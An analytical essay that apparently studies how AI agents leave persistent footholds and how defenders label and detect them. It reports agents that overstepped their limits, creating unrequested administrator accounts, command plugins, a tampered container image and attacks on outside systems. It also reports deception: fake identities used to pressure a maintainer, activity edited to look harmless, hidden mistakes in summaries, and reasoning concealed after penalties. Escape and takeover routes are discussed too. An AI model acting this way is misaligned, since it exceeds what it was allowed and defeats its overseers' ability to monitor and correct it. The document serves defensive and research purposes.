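When agents on a differently trained internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July, they found the key material in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had also left code there for producing new administrator credentials. OpenAI says the agents therefore "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target".

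That remark is reasonable about hidden programs, but the key material was itself a foothold. OpenAI's table of events shows that one of the new agents also created another administrator account that afternoon, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed the 22 administrator accounts, stopped six pods (groups of containers that a cluster runs together) and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. A combined total of 339 footholds would be misleading, because an administrator account gives access, a pod runs code and a message can influence its readers. A single message might have mattered more than a hundred of the repositories, or nobody might have read it.

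OpenAI also gives dates for only three new administrator accounts: two in June, on the server it later replaced, and one on 19 July. No public record shows when or why an agent created at least 19 of the 22 accounts. Some may have been backup ways to regain access. Others could have come from several agents independently trying the same thing, or from one agent repeating a step that had already worked.

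### AISI's agents and their abandoned accounts

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge, as part of a comparison of two simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI stopped the runs after noticing unusual data transfers.

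The most serious actions involved a public software project on GitHub. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to the project, then created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so the change was only an attempted foothold. If the maintainer had accepted it, anyone who installed the software might have received the agent's code long after the run ended.

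The accounts lasted longer. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. AISI had kept its agents in separate virtual machines, and none tried to break out, but all the machines could access the same public website.

Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when new agents also picked up what earlier ones had left. AISI's agent left instructions for others, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone meant the key material for a later run. Deliberate handover is stronger evidence than careless storage that an agent was planning beyond its own session, though careless storage can give a later agent just as much access.

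Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in the same run. The incident can therefore be divided by model as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These figures cover more than footholds, because the 19 actions also include messages to strangers and attempts to plant instructions for other AI systems. They may also be poor estimates of how often agents take unsanctioned actions. AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. And once later agents had found the accounts, their runs were no longer independent of the earlier ones. An agent that would otherwise have kept to the challenge might have behaved differently after reading another agent's offer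 of help.

### Labelling what the agents left

Elastic (2026), a security software company, mapped the Hugging Face intrusion to ATT&CK and ATLAS. The mapping lists six tactics, from Initial Access to Command and Control, but not Persistence. The same article recommends a detection rule called "Persistence via GenAI Tool", so Elastic clearly considers it possible for AI tools to establish persistence.

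There are some good reasons for the omission. Elastic mapped the breach at Hugging Face, and the disclosures it cites date from July, before OpenAI described the administrator accounts and plugins on its own server. Elastic also says that its coverage is incomplete. But noze labels the last phase of Hugging Face's timeline, on 13 July, "exfiltration, persistence, cleanup". That day had 1,130 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions, or about 6 per cent, and noze doesn't say how many belonged to each activity. The self-respawning fleet appeared two days earlier, in a phase that noze describes as movement through clusters and networks, so a reader could not find all the footholds from the phase names alone.

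Elastic's list of techniques also includes Valid Accounts, which MITRE places under Persistence, among other tactics. A program that listed each technique under every tactic MITRE assigns it would therefore add a Persistence heading that Elastic's analysts left out.

The next table lists the main things the agents left behind in both incidents, labelled from ATT&CK's July 2026 persistence list where possible. The labels are judgements based on the published descriptions. The "fit" column is about what the agent did, whether or not it was trying to keep its access.

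| Documented behaviour | Nearest label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents created administrator accounts on OpenAI's package server. | Create Account (ATT&CK) | Well. The accounts would outlast the agents' containers. |
| Agents installed plugins that ran commands on the package server. | Server Software Component (ATT&CK) | Well. The plugins gave lasting control of the application. |
| Agents obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year. | Account Manipulation (ATT&CK) | Partly. The credentials would last, but the agents did not extend a named person's or program's account. |
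| An agent replaced a trusted container image in the cache. | Implant Internal Image (ATT&CK) | Well, though no known workload ran the image. |
| Agents used leftover key material to make new administrator credentials. | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Partly. The server accepted the credentials, but the important leftover was the means of making them. |
| A script on Hugging Face's workers fetched commands every five seconds. | Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control (ATT&CK) | Well for remote control. It is unclear whether the script would survive a restart. |
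| Agents built a self-respawning fleet in Hugging Face's cluster. | Scheduled Task/Job, in its container form (ATT&CK) | Fairly well, if the cluster itself replaced whatever stopped. |
| Agents enrolled an outside computer in Hugging Face's private network. | External Remote Services (ATT&CK) | Well. The network would accept the computer until somebody removed it or its permission ended. |
| Trip-wires reported on the scorer after an agent's run ended. | Event Triggered Execution (ATT&CK) | Partly. An event set off the code, but the event was the agent's own submission. |
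| OpenAI's agents left notes and requests for other agents. | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (ATLAS) | Poorly. The text came through a legitimate tool, but no outside attacker planted it. |
| An agent in AISI's test left accounts on GitHub for others to use. | Establish Accounts, under Resource Development (ATLAS) | Partly. The label covers making the accounts, but not handing them over. |
| The same agent published instructions for using what it had left. | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (ATLAS) | Poorly. The text invited cooperation, and no outside attacker was behind it. |

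Counting partial fits, the table uses 8 of the 22 persistence techniques in the July list. Two of them, for the fleet and the enrolled computer, concern Hugging Face's own systems. Judging by noze's summary of the technical timeline, Elastic's analysts could have used it to include those two without knowing anything about OpenAI's administrator accounts.

The labels fit best where the agents changed servers in the ways human intruders do, and worst where one agent left something for another. The latter happened in both incidents, and much of the cheating research at OpenAI spread this way. A tester could bring a note within ATLAS by treating the agent that wrote it as the attacker and the agent that read it as the victim. But the agent that asked for a missing file in May wasn't attacking the agents that might read the request. They all worked for OpenAI, and a human researcher might have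 left the same note for a colleague.

An action can also match a technique well without clearly serving the tactic it is listed under. The altered container image is the best example, because OpenAI states its purpose, which was to run code on the target the agent had been told to exploit. That is closer to Execution than to Persistence, although MITRE lists the technique under Persistence. The private network is similar, since the agents used the enrolled computer to copy code from Hugging Face that same weekend. In both cases, the lasting change may have been a by-product of an immediate task.

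An analyst responding to an intrusion doesn't have to resolve this ambiguity, because the company must remove an altered image regardless of why the agent altered it. The ambiguity is a bigger problem in a propensity test. If testers count every change that could last, both the image and the enrolled computer count. If they count only changes an agent made to keep access, they have to exclude the image and probably can't decide about most of the 22 accounts.

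### Cheating, deception and footholds

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined agents at several leading AI companies in February and March 2026, before either incident. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of 44 misalignment incidents involved deception, and in five of those the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review.

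Neither figure measures how often agents establish persistence unprompted. An agent that searches for hidden test cases has cheated, but it may leave nothing on the computer afterwards. The OpenAI incident shows that cheating can lead to persistence. The agents began by looking for a way to pass impossible tasks and ended up with administrator accounts. Most cheating doesn't require that kind of access. If the answer is in a nearby file, the agent can read it and finish the task.

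According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments", but that these would not withstand a thorough investigation. In a rogue deployment, agents run without the permission of the people responsible for them. Such a deployment would be a foothold if it continued after the session that started it. But METR's conclusion is about what agents could do, not how often they try in ordinary sessions.

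AI companies also report unprompted behaviour in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. One Anthropic card cited by URIBurner describes an agent that cheated and then widened a confidence interval to make its solution look plausible, while reasoning about human review. This is evidence of unrequested concealment. A system card would be more useful for studying persistence if it reported how many accounts, scheduled jobs and changed instruction files remained after a stated number of ordinary sessions, and how many of them the user had wanted.

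### How often, and for what purpose?

The incidents can't show how often agents leave footholds unasked. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 per cent of them. But of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90 per cent joined the attack. Both percentages describe the same week, and they differ so much partly because the second includes only agents that had found the board. Neither measures how many agents left a foothold, since an agent could take part in the attack by reading another agent's results.

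The difference also matters for how testers count footholds. One foothold can make others more likely, as the board did when it gave new agents tools, credentials and assignments, so a hundred runs that share a server are not independent trials. The measured rate might stay near zero until one agent leaves something useful, then rise quickly without any change in the model. AISI's runs have the same problem on a smaller scale.

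The conditions were also unusual, because both organisations had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and the agents were working on attacks. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet. A company's report-fixing agent might create a scheduled job far more often than AISI's agents created false identities, because scheduling is ordinary work, but it might almost never create an administrator account. The incidents give no basis for estimating either rate.

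They offer slightly more evidence about motive. Agents that mainly wanted to keep running would probably have avoided actions that ended their own runs, but some of the agents at OpenAI volunteered for experiments that could crash their systems or make them lose their task. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks for the benefit of the rest. A trip-wire worked only when the agent that set it submitted and stopped.

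This is evidence that individual agents did not strongly want to survive, at least in that setting. It doesn't rule out a tendency to keep the group's work going, which would also explain why agents risked their own runs. A simpler explanation is that agents trained to finish tasks and cooperate kept doing both after they found a way to communicate. The reasoning in the transcripts is mostly about the scorer, which fits this simpler explanation.

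An administrator account looks the same whether an agent obtains it to complete the task or to keep itself running. The agent's purpose would be easier to tell after the task was finished, when an agent that needed the account only for the task would have no further use for it. OpenAI's table of events shows that an agent captured its flag at 17:34 on 19 July and that responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, which left almost no time to observe what the agent did next.

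## How do human intruders, hijacked agents and misaligned agents differ?

A human intruder, a hijacked agent or a misaligned agent could have left the nightly job on the sales server, so a tester has to look beyond the job itself to tell them apart.

| | Human intruder | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose the action serves | The intruder's, or an employer's | The outside attacker's, though the agent may treat it as part of the user's task | Usually the assigned task, pursued in a way nobody wanted. A separate aim is possible. |
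| Access at the start | None, or stolen credentials | Whatever the user or company gave the agent | Whatever the user or company gave the agent |
| Reason to want a foothold | Breaking in again takes work, and may fail once somebody fixes the flaw | The attacker can steer the agent again without planting new text | Often none. The foothold may be a by-product, or may help a later attempt at the task. |
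| Knowledge between sessions | The intruder's own memory and notes | The attacker's memory, plus whatever the agent stored | Stored files, memories and messages, plus habits from training |
| Speed and numbers | A person's typing speed, unless the intruder uses automated tools | Machine speed. One planted text can reach many agents. | Machine speed. Many copies can run at once. |
| Concealment | Often careful, since discovery ends the access | Depends on the planted text. The agent may finish the user's task normally. | Ranges from openly labelled work to edited records |

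Hijacking scales more easily than a conventional break-in, in which the intruder normally has to find each victim. Intelligibberish's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked in the Wild* (2026) points out that a single malicious website could affect thousands of agents that read it. If a stranger's comment sat in widely used reporting software, hundreds of companies might find the same nightly job on their servers, even though no intruder had accessed any of them.

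Agents carry knowledge forward in ways that have no close human equivalent. During a long run, an agent writes a summary of its work when its context fills up and continues from the summary. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of this year's incidents, describes instances of GPT-5.6 Sol that included instructions to conceal mistakes in these summaries during training. The model often followed the instructions afterwards. A monitor that covered a fifth of the samples caught this six weeks later. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent declined to invent new kinds of misalignment, and later agents that shared its notebook declined too. People noticed after three days.

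The text in the summaries and the notebook changed what happened later, even though it gave no one access to a computer and no outside attacker was involved. A tester who treats each fresh context as a new session would therefore have to count the concealment instructions as a foothold.

### Intruders who hand the work to agents

Some human intruders now let agents enter most of the commands. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes such campaigns for Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. According to Faisal's summary, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (2026), the team tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September. In each, an attacker left a web shell on a vulnerable web application and then handed over to an agent.

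The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over, about 17 times shorter. But one agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or a new one every 10.5 seconds on average, so it must have paused between bursts or repeated many commands.

Speed also affects how many footholds an intruder leaves. One agent began placing web shells within two minutes of reaching a Windows server, and over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 locations, rotating five versions. Because an agent can add copies with almost no effort, their number is weak evidence of how badly anyone wanted to return, whereas 40 ways back in after a human break-in might suggest an unusually determined attacker.

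The agent in these campaigns was a tool, neither hijacked nor misaligned. People still chose the objectives, and their instructions could include establishing persistence. ATT&CK's tactic label therefore fits, even though no human typed the commands.

Headlines do not always show how much of an attack people carried out. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using Cairn, an open-source agent framework, to breach their targets autonomously. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that human operators ran 25 operations in that campaign against at least 19 organisations, and got access or data at 10. Both descriptions can be right if a person starts each operation and an agent carries it out.

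Other investigators have seen the same increase in speed. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) investigated an attacker whose agents breached a company network in hours (*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*). *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the breach took under 10 hours and that the same work would otherwise take weeks. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) advises on recovering from intrusions by attackers who use agent frameworks built for penetration testing.

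An attacker who tries many targets quickly may get into few of them. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an attacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets by autonomous and manual means. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

A gap of 1.4 seconds is good evidence that software issued the commands. It doesn't show whether that software was an agent or an ordinary script, or who wanted the result.

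### Can techniques identify the actor?

Analysts often attribute an intrusion to a known group by comparing its techniques with the group's past behaviour. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could undermine this method. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt built from the ATT&CK page of one of five groups: APT28, APT29, APT41, APT44 (also called Sandworm) or Lazarus. Each of the five resulting attackers was run on two simulated networks, once against each of two AI defender models, for a total of 20 experiments. The defender had a 30-minute head start.

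The outcome depended on the network. On the company network, where machines could reach one another fairly freely and security tools still had default passwords, the attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten experiments. On the military network, which had stronger internal barriers, the defence held or the two sides reached a stalemate every time.

Balassone and colleagues then measured how closely each attack resembled the group it imitated:

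precision = observed techniques that are in the group's profile / all observed techniques

In the ten company-network experiments, precision ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) to 80 per cent for APT29 (33 of 41). The paper concludes that an individual with a suitable agent could plausibly pass for a state-backed group.

That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. Precision leaves out the techniques in a profile that the agent never used, and across all the experiments the agents used only 4 to 34 per cent of those that the networks allowed. Balassone and colleagues themselves say the resulting footprints bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles. Many techniques also appear in the profiles of several groups, so an agent imitating APT28 might match APT29 fairly well by accident. The evidence that the agents resembled one another is more convincing. All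 of them began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, and in 8 of the 10 company-network experiments they took over the defender's tool for managing computers and used it to send commands.

One agent playing APT44 (Sandworm) used the Linux scheduler, the same technique as the nightly job. Someone who found that job later could confidently label it T1053 and still not know whether Sandworm, an agent told to imitate Sandworm, or a coding agent repairing a report had created it. The experiments used only one attacking model and, apart from some preliminary replication, one harness, so other agents may be easier to tell apart.

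### Signs of an agent, and how well agents hide

Balassone and colleagues found no traditional evasion, such as disguised traffic, encrypted control channels or the removal of forensic evidence, although several of the imitated groups are known for it. However, their own list of techniques includes encoded commands and sabotage of the monitoring software, and the defender never detected the attacker in three of the ten company-network experiments. Commands sent through a trusted management tool look like administration, whether or not the agent chose the tool to hide.

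Agents in the Unit 42 campaigns labelled their work. They put section headings in their shell commands and wrote long explanatory comments, and in more than half the campaigns their scripts contained step-by-step reasoning. Hugging Face's responders saw other signs of an agent, which Elastic lists:

- It repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart.
- It followed technically strong moves with malformed or pointless commands.
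- It took routes that no person would choose, such as using live infrastructure to solve a benchmark.
- Its searches contained names from the benchmark.
- It produced large amounts of incoherent input.
- It left encryption keys and other material behind.

The repetition probably came from several copies working in parallel, or from one that had lost its context. This affects how to interpret a count of footholds. If the report-fixing agent creates the nightly job, loses its context and creates the job again, the server has two jobs. A human intruder's second job would look like a backup in case somebody found the first, but the agent may have created its second only because it no longer had a record of the first.

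Most of these signs distinguish an agent from a person typing, but not a hijacked agent from a misaligned one, or either from an intruder's tool. The benchmark names are an exception because they point to the task the agent was working on. On the sales server, a comment in the job's script that mentions the report would do the same, though an attacker could write that comment too.

Agents may be able to hide their activity, and a tester who assumes they are careless will miss those that do. Unit 42's sample is less likely to include intrusions that left no obvious traces. None of the prompts in *Synthetic APTs* focused on stealth, which Balassone and colleagues leave for future work. In AISI's test, when someone challenged the agent behind the false identities, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

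### Should a label describe the purpose or the effect?

An agent finishing a task can leave behind the same account, key or job as an intruder, without intending to return. A tactic label describes a purpose, so it may be false even when everyone agrees on what happened.

One response is to label the observable effect and leave intent aside. Without knowing the agent's motives, two testers can agree that a job exists, that nobody asked for it and that it still runs a week later. They do need to know what the user wanted, but they wrote the task. Elastic takes a similar approach to alerts, preferring to judge outcomes even when an approved agent is responsible.

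Lemieux and Abouzeid provide some of the best evidence for this position. For each of the year's incidents, they separately rated confidence that an agent performed the actions and confidence about why. Of the 16 entries in their table, 13 have a high rating for whether an agent performed the actions. Only one, a controlled economic experiment on pricing, has a high rating for why.

The explanation for an agent's actions can also change while the facts stay the same. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises, after being told that they had no internet access. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment, partly because the models had written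 in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards that answer. If an incident record had listed only what the model did and which systems installed the package, it would not have needed correcting, but a claim that the model thought it was in a simulation would have.

The case for keeping intent is that it determines the risk and the remedy. Suppose the company finds the unrequested nightly job. There are at least three possible histories:

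| Why the agent created the job | What might happen after the company deletes it | What the company should fix |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's comment in the code told it to | Another agent reads the comment and creates the job again | The comment, and whatever else agents read it and acted on it |
| It wanted the report to look right at the next check | Probably nothing, until the next repair | The wording of the task, or the agent's right to schedule jobs |
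| It wanted a later session in which to continue unrequested work | The agent may use another foothold, if it left one | The agent's access to the server, and perhaps the choice of model |

Every row has the same effect label. A company that looked only at the label would delete the job and might consider the matter closed, which would be roughly adequate only for the agent that wanted a tidy report. So the objection is right about the response, but it doesn't show that a tester can find out which row is true.

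An agent's explanation is a poor guide to why it acted. In follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Changing the situation and observing the agent's behaviour is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 had treated being able to reach a real company's system as permission to attack it, and its attack rate fell significantly when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised. This suggests that a misunderstanding about permission was at least part of the cause. If the nightly jobs on the sales server disappeared once the task stated that scheduling was forbidden, a similar misunderstanding would become a more likely explanation there, though an agent trying to secure a later session might also comply with an explicit rule.

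*Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (Trent, 2026) argues that there is little hidden purpose to look for in a rogue agent, because it is doing exactly what it was told or allowed to do. This describes the tidy-report case well. It is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face, because obedience alone doesn't explain why agents with very similar tasks made different choices. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused, and another that recognised it as arguably unauthorised and went ahead.

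Effect is a better basis than intent for counting footholds across many runs, because testers can apply it consistently and the totals won't change if people later revise their view of the agent's motives. Intent is better judged separately, with its own level of confidence, much as Lemieux and Abouzeid keep their two ratings apart. Labelling the nightly job "TA0003" combines effect and intent in a single judgement.

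### Is a misaligned agent like an insider?

The loss-of-control matrix compares a misaligned agent to a disloyal employee. The comparison helps explain why strong perimeter defenses give little protection. Like a system administrator, the report-fixing agent can reach the scheduler without stealing a password.

Organisations also rely on what they know about employees as people. They check references, notice resentment, and can threaten dismissal or prosecution. Little of this applies to an agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared criminological theories with 18 incidents and found no counterpart to ordinary deterrence, which depends on an offender expecting punishment. In social control theory, attachment to others, commitment, involvement and belief in the rules keep people from offending, but only belief had any counterpart in the incidents. The agents also did not look impulsive, although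 one influential theory predicts that offenders will be. In Anthropic's incidents, single instances worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Training penalties are the nearest thing to punishment for an AI agent, and they can backfire. In an experiment cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid, researchers penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning, and it learned to hide them and continued to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to human offenders who respond to policing by changing how they offend, but stress that the two need not share a cause. If a developer penalised every mention of scheduled jobs in an agent's reasoning, the agent might create just as many jobs while giving the developer less warning.

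An agent has no employment history, but a tester can put the same model through the same situation repeatedly, which an employer would probably like to do with job candidates. When Anthropic replicated its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of runs and newer models in about 30 per cent. A good record doesn't automatically carry over if the company replaces the model or changes its harness, even when the agent keeps the same name and server account.

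That account may also cover many copies of the agent. If an employee leaves a suspicious job on a system, the company can question that person, but if one of 200 agent sessions left it, that session may be over and the other 199 may have no record of it. The copies can also influence one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated, then went ahead after another agent announced in a message that authorisation had arrived. An employee might accept a colleague's word in the same way, but investigators could question both afterwards.

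The insider analogy holds up best where it doesn't depend on character. Limiting what an account can do, asking a second person to approve lasting changes and removing access when the work ends should all help, whatever the agent's reasons. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly found that theories about opportunity and supervision matched the incidents more closely than theories about motive. They describe this as a resemblance in structure, not a test of the theories.

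### Breaking in, breaking out and already being inside

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, which people tend to conflate when they talk about rogue AI. Sourbut sets aside why AI systems do them. As of October 2026, only breaking in and breaking out had happened, and Sourbut considered the other two hypothetical but perhaps near.

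ATT&CK describes break-ins well because MITRE built it to do that. An agent that enters another company's servers exploits flaws, steals credentials and moves between machines much as a human intruder does. The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in of this kind, and so was part of AISI's test, in which agents targeted outside systems. Those agents didn't have to break out first because AISI had given them internet access.

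In a breakout, the agent starts inside an environment that its own developer or tester controls, and gets past the limits on it. Individual steps still fit ATT&CK, which has a technique called Escape to Host for getting from a container to the machine that runs it. But ATT&CK usually describes an outsider who gets in and wants to stay in, and a breakout goes in the opposite direction. The foothold that matters most afterward may be a route out that later sessions can use, such as the relay that OpenAI's agents set up on Hugging Face's hosting service in May.

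In a full escape, an agent would keep running where its developer could no longer stop it. The foothold would be the agent itself, or enough copies of it to survive a clean-up. ATT&CK covers many of the steps towards an escape, such as taking over machines and creating accounts, but not the running copies themselves. The experimental worm comes closest to a full escape.

Insider infiltration is the hardest of the four to identify with ATT&CK, if it means that an AI system an organisation already trusts works against it from within. Such an agent might never exploit a flaw or steal a password. It could use its own account, edit files it is supposed to edit and schedule jobs it is allowed to schedule. Every step might match an ATT&CK technique, but a good administrator's routine work would match techniques too.

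The report-fixing agent has not broken into a system or escaped from one, and one unrequested job is far too little to call infiltration. A test that checked only for broken boundaries would miss the job, even if it gave the agent a foothold.

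## How are footholds detected, and does this work for agents?

The report-fixing agent's nightly job would probably leave a record somewhere on the company's server. Whether anyone notices it depends on detection engineering, the work of writing, testing and maintaining rules that turn such records into alerts. Detection engineers developed their methods to catch human intruders. Unlike an intruder, an agent often has a legitimate reason to create jobs or accounts on a company's machines.

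### From a technique to a rule

A detection engineer usually begins by choosing a technique to look for, such as Cron, the Linux form of Scheduled Task/Job. ATT&CK's pages list attackers that have used each technique, so the engineer can start with the techniques used by the attackers most likely to target the company.

The engineer then works out what records the technique leaves. Creating a scheduled job changes a file, and the operating system may also log the command and the account that ran it. A rule can search only the records the company collects, and some are more useful than others. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) scores sources of records on qualities such as how much detail they give, how much data they generate, how quickly they report an event, and how hard it is for an intruder to evade detection.

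The rule is a search with conditions and often exceptions. For the sales server, it might alert whenever anything other than the company's software updater adds a scheduled job. To test the rule, the engineer performs the technique and checks that the alert appears. For example, Elastic's team emulated an attack through Linux printing software, studied the logs and wrote a rule that caught all 33 of the team's attempts.

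Such a test shows that a rule can catch an attack, but not how often it will flag ordinary work. The engineer also has to run the rule on normal activity and tune it by adding exceptions or requiring further evidence. Rules then need continual upkeep. The training company SANS warns that a rule that was solid three years ago may entirely miss today's variant of an attack, and that most teams give upkeep a low priority. Changes to ATT&CK also create work. Elastic published the guide *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* for customers who had to relabel their own rules after MITRE retired the Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026.

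In 2018, MITRE added a plain-text note on detection to each ATT&CK technique. Version 18, released in October 2025, replaced these notes with detection strategies and analytics. A detection strategy is an approach to catching one technique, and an analytic is the logic for doing so on one platform, such as Linux. According to MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, a strategy typically has one to three analytics, and each analytic names the logs to search and links them to data components. Data components are types of recorded event, such as Scheduled Job Creation, Service Creation and User Account Creation.

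An engineer interested in the nightly job could start with MITRE's strategy "Cross-Platform Detection of Cron Job Abuse for Persistence and Execution". A nightly job can serve both of those tactics.

Version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK had 691 detection strategies for company networks, as many as its techniques and sub-techniques combined. The current version 20 has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics, by MITRE's count, for 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Almost every entry therefore comes with advice on detection. But there is no strategy for a foothold that isn't listed as a technique, and the July 2026 persistence list had no technique for an altered agent memory.

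ATT&CK helps least with tuning, because MITRE can't know which accounts at a particular company normally schedule jobs. Tuning is the hardest part of detecting an agent's footholds.

### What a coverage claim is worth

Security companies often advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover. The most detailed check of such claims is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues at the University of Illinois, 2024), which compared the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. It counted a technique as covered if a product had at least one rule labelled with that technique. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used rules from October 2022 and version 11 of ATT&CK.

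By that measure, the products covered 48 to 55 per cent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. But many of the rules were ones that the companies themselves considered minor. When the researchers kept only the rules with a high risk score, coverage fell from 52 to 25 per cent for Splunk and from 48 to 26 per cent for Elastic. (Carbon Black did not publish risk scores.)

Persistence had better rule coverage than any other tactic. Of its 19 techniques, 18 had a rule in at least one product, and 12 had rules in all three. Scheduled Task/Job was among the ten techniques with the most rules overall. So if detection fails for agents, a general shortage of persistence rules is unlikely to be the reason.

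Of the 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any of the products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of these 53 and found that the most common reason, which applied to 21, was the lack of an effective way to detect the technique. Another 13 involved infrastructure other than the computers that the products monitor, and nine depended on which applications a customer used. Full coverage would therefore require many poor rules, so a product that covers a lower percentage of the techniques may be better.

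The products also labeled the same threats inconsistently. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of them, no two products agreed on a single technique. In one example, all three products had a rule for detecting a program that takes over another program's access rights, and a single recorded event would have triggered all three rules. Splunk's rule listed Persistence among its tactics, but Elastic's did not. Testers counting "persistence alerts" would therefore count the same agent action if they used Splunk's rule but not if they used Elastic's.

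MITRE staff told the researchers that they already warned people against treating the catalogue as a bingo card. A cyber-risk assessment company said its customers did so anyway and took 90 per cent coverage to mean they were "90% secure".

More recently, Feffer (2026) tried to measure coverage in greater depth in *Beyond the Heatmap*, by counting the ways to perform each technique and how many of them a company's rules detect. On Windows, for example, someone can create a scheduled task with the scheduling tool, with a script, or by editing the system's settings directly, and each leaves different traces. If there are eight ways to perform a technique and the rules detect two, Feffer reports coverage of 2/8, where the usual chart would just show the technique in green.

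Feffer also distinguishes a rule's robustness from its precision. A robust rule relies on something an intruder can't easily change, and a precise rule rarely mistakes ordinary activity for an attack. These qualities often conflict. For example, a rule that matches a known hostile file name is precise, but it becomes useless once the attacker renames the file. A rule that flags any new scheduled job is much harder to get around, but it also flags every job that an administrator or a coding agent creates for legitimate reasons.

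The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applied this approach to 144 public rules for Windows security logs, and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) presents a system that assigns techniques directly from low-level records of what a computer did instead of relying on written rules, partly because existing rules cover only a fraction of the catalogue. It also notes that closely related techniques often involve the same low-level operations, so better records won't remove all the ambiguity.

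### When creating jobs is part of the agent's work

Some security companies now sell detection rules for AI tools. Elastic, for example, suggests keeping four such rules on wherever agents run, though this is evidence only of what one company offers and recommends. One of the four is called "Persistence via GenAI Tool." Another covers unusual programs that modify an AI tool's configuration, which could catch some changes to instruction files. If that rule works as its name suggests, it may not detect an agent editing its own instruction file, because the agent is not an unusual program to find there.

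Rules like these can use process lineage, the record of which program started which. A security tool can therefore often tell that a coding agent started the command that created a scheduled job. This works less well when the job later runs, because the scheduler starts it, not the agent. It also works less well on other machines. If the agent creates an account on a shared server, the server's log may show only that one account created another, with no sign that an AI tool was involved.

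Elastic advises customers to keep alerts on for serious outcomes even when a known, approved agent causes them. It recommends tuning out noisy routine actions according to what started them and what the machine is for, such as repeated package installations on a build server. This seems sensible, but it is harder to apply to footholds than to stolen passwords. Elastic mentions persistence as an outcome worth an alert, but leaves it out of its list of four outcomes that customers should never tune out: unexpected programs starting on a server, the collection of credentials, the use of those credentials, and connections to unusual destinations. A report-fixing agent should almost never do any of these, but it might create a scheduled job every week because somebody asked for one.

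This is the main obstacle. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month, and 10 of them leave a foothold that nobody wanted. Its rule catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags 500 sessions in which the agent made a legitimate change. These figures are invented, and they assume at most one alert per session. The share of alerts that are real is

precision = real alerts / all alerts = 9 / (9 + 500) = 1.8%

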